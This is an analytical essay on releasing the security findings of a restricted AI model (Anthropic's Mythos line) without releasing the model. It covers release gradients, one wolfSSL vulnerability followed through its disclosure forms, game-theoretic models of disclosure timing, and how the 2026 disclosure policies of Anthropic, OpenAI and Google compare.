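# Releasing what a restricted AI model discovers without releasing the model

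## What can be released when a model is not

Some AI models have abilities that their developers consider too dangerous to offer to the public. A developer can withhold such a model and still release what it finds, such as a flaw in a widely used program and its fix, or the proof of a theorem. In this findings-only release, recipients get the model's results but cannot use the model. A finding here is a discrete result that people can state, check and act on without the model that produced it. A restricted model is one that its developer keeps for its own use or offers only to parties it has chosen.

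On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, together with a programme for using it to repair software. The launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains why Anthropic did not plan a general release. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose skill at security work came from its skill at programming and reasoning, and Anthropic judged it better than all but the most expert humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to reach the same level before long, so withholding the model could do little more than give defenders time to prepare. Under Project Glasswing, eleven partner organisations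 and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software would use that time to search their own systems with the model before attackers had anything like it.

Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. On 2 June it admitted about 150 more organisations and repeated that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A company can benefit from such statements. On launch day, the software developer Willison (2026) remarked in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build excitement about it. He still thought the caution was justified, largely because maintainers of Linux and of the download tool curl had begun to say that AI-assisted bug reports, until recently mostly worthless,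 were now often right. The maintainers' comments are evidence about AI models in general, and Willison was not a partner and could not try Mythos Preview.

### From weights to findings

The most far-reaching option is to release the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are enough to run the model on suitable computers. Anyone who has them can copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let the public send requests, so it can filter answers, watch for abuse and block people who misuse the model. It can also limit this access to a few vetted users. Or it can release only the model's findings, without letting anyone outside send requests to the model.

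Earlier accounts of this range leave out the last option. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted release practice from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or similar interface, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Every level describes access to a system or its parts. Solaiman mentions results only in passing, under the fully closed level, noting that companies had shown the public selected pictures from image generators that nobody else could use, and that such selections "can be cherry-picked". A patch, unlike those pictures, is useful whatever one thinks of the model behind it, but the warning still applies, because the developer chooses which findings to release and a list of successes doesn't show how often the model was wrong. The developer has to publish that figure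 separately. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May did so, reporting that about nine in ten of the supposedly serious open-source flaws reviewers had assessed by then were real.

The other early account, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), supplies the term for letting chosen parties use a model. It starts from the observation that a model is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. Under structured access, a developer lets people use the tool but keeps the information. One set of controls limits who may use the model and for what, and another is meant to stop users from modifying or reproducing it.

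Shevlane preferred lending to selective publication, and his reasons also apply to findings. He argued that there is no level of detail at which someone given practical know-how knows enough to do good but too little to do harm. The donor also cannot revoke the information later, and the recipient can pass it on. He had models and code in mind, but a report of a software flaw is practical know-how too, and the details a maintainer needs to repair the flaw also help an attacker exploit it. A finding is still less dangerous than the model because, unlike a leaked model, it concerns only one flaw in one program and loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the repair.

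The difference in revocability was tested in practice in 2026, when a US export control directive suspended all access to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that Anthropic restored access for selected organisations in late June with the government's permission. During the suspension, organisations that depended on the model could not use it, but those that had already received a patch kept it.

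### Partners and maintainers

Project Glasswing used both arrangements. Its partners had structured access, meaning they could use Mythos Preview under conditions but did not get the weights. They could choose which of their systems to examine, ask the model further questions and have it draft repairs. Most maintainers of open-source software (the people who look after freely available code and release new versions of it) got only reports. Anthropic itself ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its staff or an outside security firm then reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity, checked whether a fix already existed and wrote to the maintainers. Some maintainers asked for reports without this vetting, and Anthropic sent them.

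A dishonest employee of a partner might try to use the model against someone else's software, and only Anthropic's controls would prevent it. A report gave a dishonest maintainer only one flaw, in a program the maintainer already controlled. But maintainers could not choose what the model examined, and projects that Anthropic did not scan received nothing. Maintainers who had only a report also could not use the model to help fix the flaw. Several told Anthropic that they lacked capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

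The division was never strict. The Linux Foundation was among the launch partners, and the launch text invited individual maintainers to apply for access through a separate programme. In August Anthropic introduced an intermediate form, in which customers of its scanning service, Claude Security, could have Mythos 5 search code they owned. They received a list of flaws with suggested fixes but could not ask the model for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can address the model directly and try to steer it, and much lower when the user receives only a specific product such as a patch or an alert. Shevlane had described a similar arrangement in laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen the orders and send customers the sequence without giving them access to the machine.

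Such a customer still chooses the code the model works on, so this is a very limited form of structured access. Another variant comes closer to findings-only release, because a security firm has the structured access and its client receives only findings. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) let an approved firm use the model on behalf of a client, provided that the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed and never sees the model's raw output.

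### One flaw in six forms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in a design, that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the users who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no patch exists when attackers or the public learn of it, so defenders have had zero days to prepare. (Anthropic's launch text uses the term more broadly, for any flaw that the software's own developers did not know about.) A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. An organisation can reserve a number before it publishes any details.

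Mythos Preview found a flaw, CVE-2026-5194, in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. The library checks certificates, the digital documents that a device uses to confirm that a website belongs to the organisation it names. Versions before 5.9.1 left out some of the necessary checks, so an attacker could forge a certificate and put up a false banking site that an affected device would accept as genuine. Anthropic's public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, lets readers follow the flaw from one form to the next.

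The simplest thing to release is a count of the flaws found. At the launch, outsiders learned that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, but nobody can repair or attack anything with only a number like that. Readers can prepare for many updates, but they have to take the number on trust, and the available totals measure very different things. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) gives at least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners between April and July. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports one researcher's tally of 217 flaws fixed after seven months.

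Anthropic published cryptographic hashes so that others could later check its claims about unpatched flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Recovering the text from its hash is impractical, but once the text is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the published one. The record dates the hash for the wolfSSL finding to 26 March. Outsiders cannot check it yet because Anthropic still withholds the exact text, which mentions other findings that remain secret.

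A private report is the first form of release that lets anyone fix the flaw. wolfSSL's maintainers received one on 26 March and acknowledged it the same day. It contained the fault's location, its cause and a proposed repair. Until a patch exists, such a report is about as useful to someone who steals it as to a maintainer, so safety depends on the few people who have it keeping it secret.

The patch followed thirteen days later, on 8 April, in version 5.9.1. It protects users who install it, even if they don't know there was a flaw. But because the code is open, anyone can compare the new version with the old. Willison did this on launch day with a different finding, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Starting from a general public description, he found the notice of the repair and then the line of code that the maintainers had added. He did this out of curiosity and built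 no attack.

The patch came with an advisory, a short public notice that tells users whether a flaw affects them. The version carried by Openwall (2026), a security project, on 14 April rates the flaw critical, names the configurations at risk and recommends the new version of the software. MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, lists the affected versions as 3.12.0 up to but not including 5.9.1. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) shows a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An administrator can use this information to decide what to update and how soon. But the advisory's description is mild, mentioning only reduced security in certificate-based authentication, and Anthropic did not publicly describe the false bank website until 22 May. Someone who read the description and skipped the score might well have put off the update.

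The advisory thanks Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, and wolfSSL thanks several teams in its release announcement for good "AI-assisted vulnerability reports", but neither notice mentions Mythos Preview. Users of the library got the full benefit of the finding without needing to know the model existed.

Anthropic published its full write-up on 2 June, 55 days after the patch. The write-up explains what caused the flaw and outlines how an attacker could have used it. Developers of other libraries can now look for the same mistake in their own code, and researchers can judge whether the flaw was as grave as Anthropic said. Attackers can also study the write-up to target devices that still run an old version. This is the reason to wait until users have had time to update before publishing.

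The last form is a working exploit, which Mythos Preview built for this flaw. Anthropic left demonstration code out of the write-up and invited readers who need it to ask. A defender can use an exploit to test whether a device is really safe, which an advisory alone does not allow, but an attacker can use it without understanding the flaw. Even so, an exploit works only on systems that have this flaw, whereas someone with unrestricted use of the model could look for others.

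### What is restricted in December 2026

Claude Mythos 5.2, the current model in the Mythos line, is still restricted, though in a different way from its predecessor in April. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which any customer can use. Mythos lacks Fable's strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to authorised organisations, as Gangwar (2026) also reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. Anthropic is therefore now withholding a set of abilities inside a model that the public already uses, and the restriction depends on how well the filters block them. The company sets those filters to stop most security work on its public models because, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*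 (2026), the skills that help a team fix a flaw can help someone else exploit it.

Admission has also become easier. Since October applicants have had three tiers to choose from, each with its own safeguards. The lowest covers defensive work and is open to individuals who verify their identity and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Open-source maintainers, who in April could expect only a report, can now also apply for the model through this tier. The highest tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. It allows 25 users by default, and the US government takes part in the review. On 30 November Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026).

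OpenAI has mainly restricted models as a step towards releasing them. In June, it first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed its next model, Astra, in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, a first for one of its models. It chose to prepare stronger safeguards for a release rather than withhold the model.

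Models that a laboratory uses only in-house are harder to list, since outsiders depend on the laboratory to announce them. The most closed systems on Solaiman's scale are known only to a small group within the developer. A laboratory can share a model's findings before announcing the model. For example, wolfSSL's maintainers received their report twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

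## The case for releasing findings, premise by premise

Anthropic called its restriction on Mythos Preview temporary, and a temporary measure can work even if developers couldn't keep it up for years. Findings-only release counts as stable here if it keeps its benefits as rival models improve and no party able to end it has good reason to.

Several parties could end this arrangement. The developer can release the model to everyone or stop sharing its findings. A rival can publish an equally strong model, or a recipient can leak a finding. A government can also cut off access, as the American directive on Mythos 5 did for a time.

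Firms such as iDefense once paid people for reports of software flaws and shared the details only with their own clients. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang compared this arrangement with a public coordinator that warns everybody, and found that the unregulated private market almost always did worse for society. According to *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020), they also found that such a broker always has an incentive to leak the flaw, because a leak endangers mainly people who have not subscribed and so makes a subscription worth more. A developer that kept its findings for paying customers would face the same temptation, while one that reported them to maintainers free of charge would have much less to gain from a leak.

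### The five premises

Written out, the argument for findings-only release rests on these premises:

1. Recipients can act on the findings in time.
2. Defenders gain more from the findings than attackers do.
3. A released finding does not hand attackers the means of attack.
4. The published outputs do not pass on the model's ability.
5. Others do not soon find the same things.

If all five premises hold, a developer can give the public much of the model's benefit while withholding its dangerous abilities, and can keep doing so as rivals improve.

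If recipients cannot act in time, reports pile up into a list of unfixed flaws that anyone who steals it can use to find vulnerable software. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places the bottleneck in checking reports and in making and shipping repairs, especially in open source, where the number of reports can grow at machine speed but maintainers' time and money do not. However, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared ten years of public vulnerability data and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026 while the overall time from report to fix hardly changed. These figures may not yet include reports still waiting in a queue.

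If defenders gain less than attackers, the developer would do better to withhold its findings. Publication draws attacks on systems that users have not yet updated, but repair removes flaws that attackers had not found. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) tries to measure both effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the overall balance between attack and defence open. It adds that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers don't face this constraint. Findings-only release avoids part of that difficulty, since a hospital can install a patch from its usual supplier without adopting any AI tool.

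The premise about the means of attack is narrower. Defenders might gain more overall even if some findings served as ready instructions for attackers, but a developer that distributed such instructions would undercut its own reason for withholding the model. Whether a finding can serve as instructions depends largely on how much detail the developer releases. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws published in full with flaws published under limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack.

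If a model's outputs pass on its ability, withholding the weights achieves little, because a rival could train its own model on the published patches, proofs or reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). And if others soon find the same flaws, attackers may know about them before the repairs are out, in which case withholding the model would not protect anyone.

### Opening the model, or keeping quiet

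Those who prefer openness think one developer cannot do all that the first premise requires. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI makes it profitable to attack the many small systems that attackers used to ignore. Defenders therefore need their own offensive agents to predict, at the same scale, which flaws attackers will use. A developer's reports cannot replace these agents, because the developer chooses what to scan and never sees most private code. Openness also looks less risky if the ability is already spreading. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025, before the restricted models of 2026, AI agents could discover, confirm and patch real flaws without human help, and that open-weight models matched them in discovery and confirmation within months. But structured access also gives defenders offensive tools, while an open release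 gives attackers the same tools on the same day.

The opposite policy keeps both model and findings secret. The strongest argument for it dates from 2004, when Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a flaw. If the researcher tells the vendor, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they attack machines that nobody has updated. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher stays silent and nobody else ever finds the flaw, the cost is zero. If attackers find it, they first exploit it privately, at a cost C_priv, and the public phase follows anyway. With p as the chance that attackers find it, telling the vendor lowers the expected cost only if

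p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

The private phase must cost more than (1 − p)/p times as much as the public one. That means more than nine times as much if p is 0.1, but if p is 0.5, the private phase only has to cost more than the public one.

Rescorla estimated p from the rate at which people reported flaws in released software. Two finders will often hit on the same flaw if the stock of flaws is limited and being used up, but hardly ever if it is practically endless. The data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean no depletion. Even if attackers eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet delays the harm, and most people would rather suffer a given harm later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if discovery by attackers was at least about 12% worse than discovery by a researcher.

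Ozment, at the University of Cambridge, replied with data on rediscovery and found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's older code were declining. A later analysis with more data confirmed the decline but found that it began later and was slower. A reader on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, people looking for bugs tend to find the same ones, and Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. The objection is probably stronger now, since people who use similar models may well search in similar ways.

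Rescorla's formula also shows that the case for findings-only release needs more than its fifth premise. The case is strongest when others are likely to find the flaw over some years but unlikely to find it in the weeks that a repair takes. If nobody else would ever find the flaw, it is better not to disclose it, and if everybody will find it next week, a report comes too late. Rescorla noted as an exception that a vendor of closed software may be able to include a repair in a routine update without announcing it, which lowers C_pub and could make finding flaws worthwhile after all. Open-source maintainers generally cannot do this, because anyone can read their changes.

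### How long to wait

Someone who has decided to disclose a finding must still choose when. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a planner who sets a disclosure deadline and a vendor who decides when to patch. The best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to stop it from delaying. The industry's usual 90 days is a deadline of this kind.

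Later models added choices by users and attackers. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010) let the vendor choose how much to invest in security as well as whether to disclose. As *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes their model, an update protects only the users who install it, while publishing it helps attackers find the flaw. Canann, in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, found that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for a zero-day takes the attacker little effort. When the search is hard, an announcement saves the attacker that effort. AI makes the search easier, which by this reasoning strengthens the case for disclosure, as long as enough users install the updates.

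Landolt and colleagues draw three conditions from this literature. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before anyone else finds it, and users must have time to update before someone turns the patch into an exploit. They think AI is making all three less likely to hold. They also think the developer's decision about who gets a new model, and when, now matters more than the date of any one disclosure.

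### The Oracle's Gambit

They treat that decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy first and the others respond as well as they can. The laboratory moves first, by choosing how many rounds to keep a new model from attackers. With zero rounds, everyone gets it at once. With a longer window, the defender has it immediately and the attacker must wait. Under the last option, which the paper calls an embargo, neither side gets the new model and both carry on with the old one. (An embargo in the ordinary sense covers a finding that some parties know and others don't.)

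The defender and attacker then race over one to three flaws for 48 one-week rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side attempts one step per round. Five capability rates give the chance that an attempt succeeds, and each player's rates are determined by the model they can use.

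| Chance of success per attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw (both sides) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Writing an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turning a patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Writing a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Testing a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

An attacker with a working exploit can use it in every remaining round. Each use does damage d × (1 − coverage), where coverage is the share of users who have installed the patch. Coverage is zero until the patch ships and then rises by 0.11 a round, so the last users are safe after about nine weeks. This rate comes from an industry average of 63 days to repair a flaw. The attacker gains what the defender loses. Landolt and colleagues solve the game by working backwards from the last round. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed amount for every round it withholds the model.

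Nobody can observe the capability rates directly, so Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulate a panel of five security experts, gave the panel benchmark results and the models' documentation, and averaged the estimates.

With these rates, upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's welfare (from −13.79 to −13.22). Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 while the defender used Mythos Preview raised the defender's welfare to −9.47 and cut the attack frequency to 0.26. Their main result is therefore that the capability gap between the two sides matters and the shared level does not. For the release of Mythos Preview, the best window of early access for defenders was 24 rounds, about 168 days. When they varied the rates within the panel's range of disagreement, some early access was the best policy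 in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models compared.

They explain the result by saying that an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender must also test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. The panel's rates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A step with success rate κ takes 1/κ rounds on average, so adding up the steps gives each side's average time for a single flaw, leaving aside attacks built from a patch. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender ships a patch after about 35 rounds and the attacker is ready after 39. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the defender needs about 10 rounds and the attacker 7. The defender falls behind because, with the newer models, the estimated success rate rose more than sixfold for writing exploits but only about threefold for testing patches. A new model that mainly helped people write and test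 patches could be safe to share at once, even in this game.

The laboratory's options do not include findings-only release. A laboratory that shares only findings gives neither side the new model, so neither side's rate changes. The defender does start further along, because someone else has already done the first step or two. The result about the gap therefore supports structured access, but supports findings-only release only by analogy.

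### A toy race

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose each step has a 0.5 chance of succeeding in each round, and so takes two rounds on average, except shipping a finished patch, which always takes one. A defender who starts from nothing must find the flaw, write the patch, test it and ship it, which takes 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 rounds on average. A defender who receives the finding needs 5, and one who receives a patch that only needs testing needs 3. An attacker who must find the flaw and write an exploit needs 4. If the attacker's chance of finding the flaw is only 0.1 a round, finding it takes 10 rounds on average, which raises the attacker's total to 12.

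Averages hide close races, so the table also gives the chance that the attacker has an exploit before the patch ships.

| What the defender starts with | Average rounds to ship | Attacker ready first, if finding chance is 0.5 | Attacker ready first, if finding chance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 81% | 32% |
| The finding | 5 | 59% | 19% |
| An untested patch | 3 | 22% | 6% |

Against an attacker with an equally good model, a defender who receives a bare report is more likely to lose than to win, while one who also receives a patch is more likely to win. Against the weaker attacker, the defender is more likely to win even without help, but the chance of losing is still about one in three, which is high for a flaw in software that banks use. A bare report lowers it to about one in five. The recipients' speed and the attackers' chance of finding the same flaw therefore have to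 be judged together, because how quickly a maintainer must act to be safe depends on how good the attackers are at searching. The table also stops when the fix ships, before most users have installed it.

The same calculation with the panel's rates allows a comparison that Landolt and colleagues did not make. A defender who has only Opus 4.6 but receives the finding ships after 8.6 rounds on average. A defender who has Mythos Preview and starts from nothing needs 10.2, and an attacker with Opus 4.6 needs 11.7. A report can thus be worth more to the defender than access to the model when the developer has already found the flaw, but access is worth more for flaws the developer never looked for.

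### Where the model is weak

Both players in the game can see how far the other has got with each flaw. Landolt and colleagues point out that this makes the defender look stronger than it is, since real defenders don't know what attackers hold. They argue that the choice of release policy stays the same because the protection comes from the capability gap. That argument does not apply to releasing findings, because the attacker in the game can also see which flaw the defender has found and concentrate on it. In practice, much of a flaw's protection before it is patched comes from keeping the report confidential. A model of findings-only release would have to include information that only one side has.

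The game also treats attempts as independent, both across one side's repeated tries and between the two sides. Real attempts are probably correlated in both ways. A model that misreads a piece of code may misread it every time, so an average rate of 0.1 can include some flaws that it finds at once and others that it never finds. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Mythos when told which file to search, and Kimi K2 found none. When attackers use models similar to the developer's, the next flaws they find will probably be the ones that the developer finds most easily, so the head start is shortest for the flaws that make up most of the reports.

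With at most three flaws, the game cannot show what happens when thousands arrive. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this as a queue. If a system has U undiscovered flaws, searchers find each at a rate λ, AI multiplies that rate by k, and a share θ of the results is worth acting on, then the backlog stays under control only while

θ × k × λ × U < μ,

where μ is the number of repairs the organisation can make in the same time. Beyond that point extra findings add to the backlog, and overloaded staff also get worse at picking out the urgent ones. In a program that nobody changes, the surge passes as the stock of flaws runs down. If new code keeps adding flaws, repair capacity has to match the inflow for good. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems, most of them linked through a few hubs, with discovery running eight times faster than before. Doubling repair capacity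 brought an index of risk down to 0.66, while weakening the links between systems by 60% left it at 0.83. The inputs are assumptions and describe no real organisation. Still, the condition makes the first premise precise, and a developer can help to meet it by sending fewer reports or by sending patches with them.

The claim that the shared level does not matter may also depend on the short horizon. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved that defenders of AI systems eventually close off every attack in a finite set, provided that each remaining attack keeps some chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. Under those conditions, giving everyone a better model could help defenders finish sooner. But *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a model in which the expected number of exploits stays finite only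 if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the repair of flaws, and a developer that hands over reports speeds up only discovery.

The calibration is also weak. One language model played all five experts, so their estimates are not independent, and their disagreement probably understates how uncertain the rates are. The estimated rate for writing exploits more than tripled between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, both public models, yet Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack.

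Two gaps in the game affect stability. First, it has only one laboratory, so the attacker stays a generation behind for as long as that laboratory wishes. A 168-day window starting at the announcement of Mythos Preview would have ended on 22 September 2026, three weeks after OpenAI placed Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. Second, the length of the window depends on the laboratory's cost of waiting, which no public data reveal. Landolt and colleagues set this cost at 0.05 per round, on a scale where the loss from a fully effective attack is 1, and found that a higher cost shortens the window. They concede that a laboratory weighing its own costs may open the model sooner than would be best for society. A developer that releases only findings bears a similar cost for as long as it keeps the model off the market.

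## Disclosure rules when bugs come by the thousand

A developer that releases only findings depends on other people to repair what its model finds, so the first premise holds only if they can do so in time. In software, finders and maintainers usually follow a process called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the maintainer about the flaw and how to reproduce it. The maintainer confirms it, writes and tests a fix, and releases the fix with an advisory. The finder then publishes the technical details, often after waiting a few more weeks so users can update. If the maintainer doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, to contact them. Many finders also set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists.

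### Where the 90 days came from

The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Project Zero gave every vendor. Project Zero is a Google team that has looked for flaws in Google's and other companies' software since 2014. SecurityWeek's *Google Updates Controversial Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists 45 days for the CERT Coordination Center and 120 for HP's Zero Day Initiative. Before Project Zero, its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes then took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team chose 90 days as an ambitious period that vendors could meet, so the deadline is based on how fast vendors could work, not on how long flaws stay secret.

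Vendors responded to the deadline by fixing most flaws in time. Of the 154 Project Zero flaws they had fixed by February 2015, 85% were fixed within 90 days, as were 95% of the newer ones (Google, 2015). By January 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of the team's reports in time (Willis, 2020). iTnews' *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy* reports that some vendors and researchers had criticized the rule as too strict. The team softened it, adding a 14-day grace period in 2015 and, in 2021, a 30-day wait between a patch and the publication of details. By July 2025, it had made 2,131 reports under the deadline and published only 95 of them without a patch.

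A deadline like this suits a finder who sends a few reports to a vendor who answers. It also helps if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, but Project Zero never relied on that, and set a deadline partly because attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers. It relied much more on vendors rarely missing the deadline. The team argued that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because such cases are few, a fix usually follows soon, and anyone skilled enough to turn the report into an attack could probably have managed without it. This argument is much weaker when thousands of flaws are unfixed and AI models can supply much of the skill.

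### What the laboratories promise now

Google and Anthropic both tightened their rules in November 2026, three days apart. OpenAI's published policy dates from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for publication | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 if high or critical and 45 otherwise | None | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
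| More time | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress; longer for unusually hard repairs | Case by case | Rare exceptions, five in 12 years |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish, no set date | 7 days |
| Early public notice | A hash, then severity ratings | None by default | Vendor, product and date of report |
| Full details after a patch | 30 days later (45 until 2027) | Usually when the maintainer agrees | On the deadline, whenever the patch came |
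| Human check | A researcher generally confirms the flaw | A security engineer reviews each report | An expert checks reports by the AI agent Big Sleep |

Project Zero no longer waits 30 days after a patch to publish a flaw's details. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with language models can work out the flaw from a patch almost at once, so the wait had come to offer a "false sense of secrecy". The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team now publishes details on a fixed day. If a vendor patches on day 47, the details come out on day 90 instead of day 77. If it patches on day 90, they come out that same day instead of on day 120. Users therefore get more time to update than before when a vendor patches early, but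 no time before the details are public when it patches on the last day.

Anthropic gave similar reasons for its change. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the company is seeing the same bugs rediscovered more often and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. The policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is not entirely clear about what is published when. In it, Anthropic promises to release details at the deadline or when a patch is out, whichever comes first, but later promises to wait 30 days after a patch before releasing full technical details. These promises are consistent only if the details released first are a short notice. VulnCheck, a security company, had already complained in June that the earlier version contradicted itself. The new deadlines also do not cover findings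 that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that Anthropic has not stated which deadline these follow.

Google's and Anthropic's early notices serve different people. Google introduced its notice in 2025 for companies that build products on other firms' components. Willis (2025) described an "upstream patch gap", in which, for example, the maker of a chip driver has a fix but the phone makers that use the driver have not yet passed it on. Within about a week of each report, Project Zero now publishes the vendor, the product and the date, with no technical details. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind, joined the trial. Anthropic publishes a hash that outsiders can check later,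 and it reveals the project's name only when the disclosure period ends. Phone makers learn nothing from a hash, but attackers don't learn where to look either. That secrecy may matter more now than in 2025, since an attacker can set a model to search a named component with little effort.

OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the growth in AI-found bugs. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to repair. Google and Anthropic now worry more that someone else will find the same bug. Both concerns can apply to the same flaw, which may take longer to fix and also stay secret for less time. But without a deadline, a slow vendor has little reason to hurry, a problem Google's researchers saw before 2014. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*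 (2025) does allow it to publish without consent if a maintainer cannot be reached or fails to act with due diligence.

### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic's figures for open-source software are the best public evidence on whether maintainers can keep up. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of these. Of the 1,752, they judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws. If the same rates held for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious flaws.

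Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers by then. It had reported 175 of these with only the model's own severity rating and no outside assessment, so the 530 were not simply a subset of the 1,094. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic offered three explanations. Many reports were still well within their 90 days, it had probably missed some fixes that maintainers released without an advisory, and even its fairly slow stream of reports was adding to the load on overworked maintainers. It also put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, close to the 13 days that wolfSSL needed. But this average can cover only flaws that already have a patch, so it doesn't show how long the other 455 would take.

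Companies that searched their own code patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model less capable than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic did not break these down by severity, so they may have been easier to fix on average. Anthropic said the work went faster because the companies were repairing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer who hears of the flaw from outside. If so, much of the delay comes from handing the finding over, which is the step that findings-only release adds.

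The latest totals are for 2 November 2026 and cover every severity.

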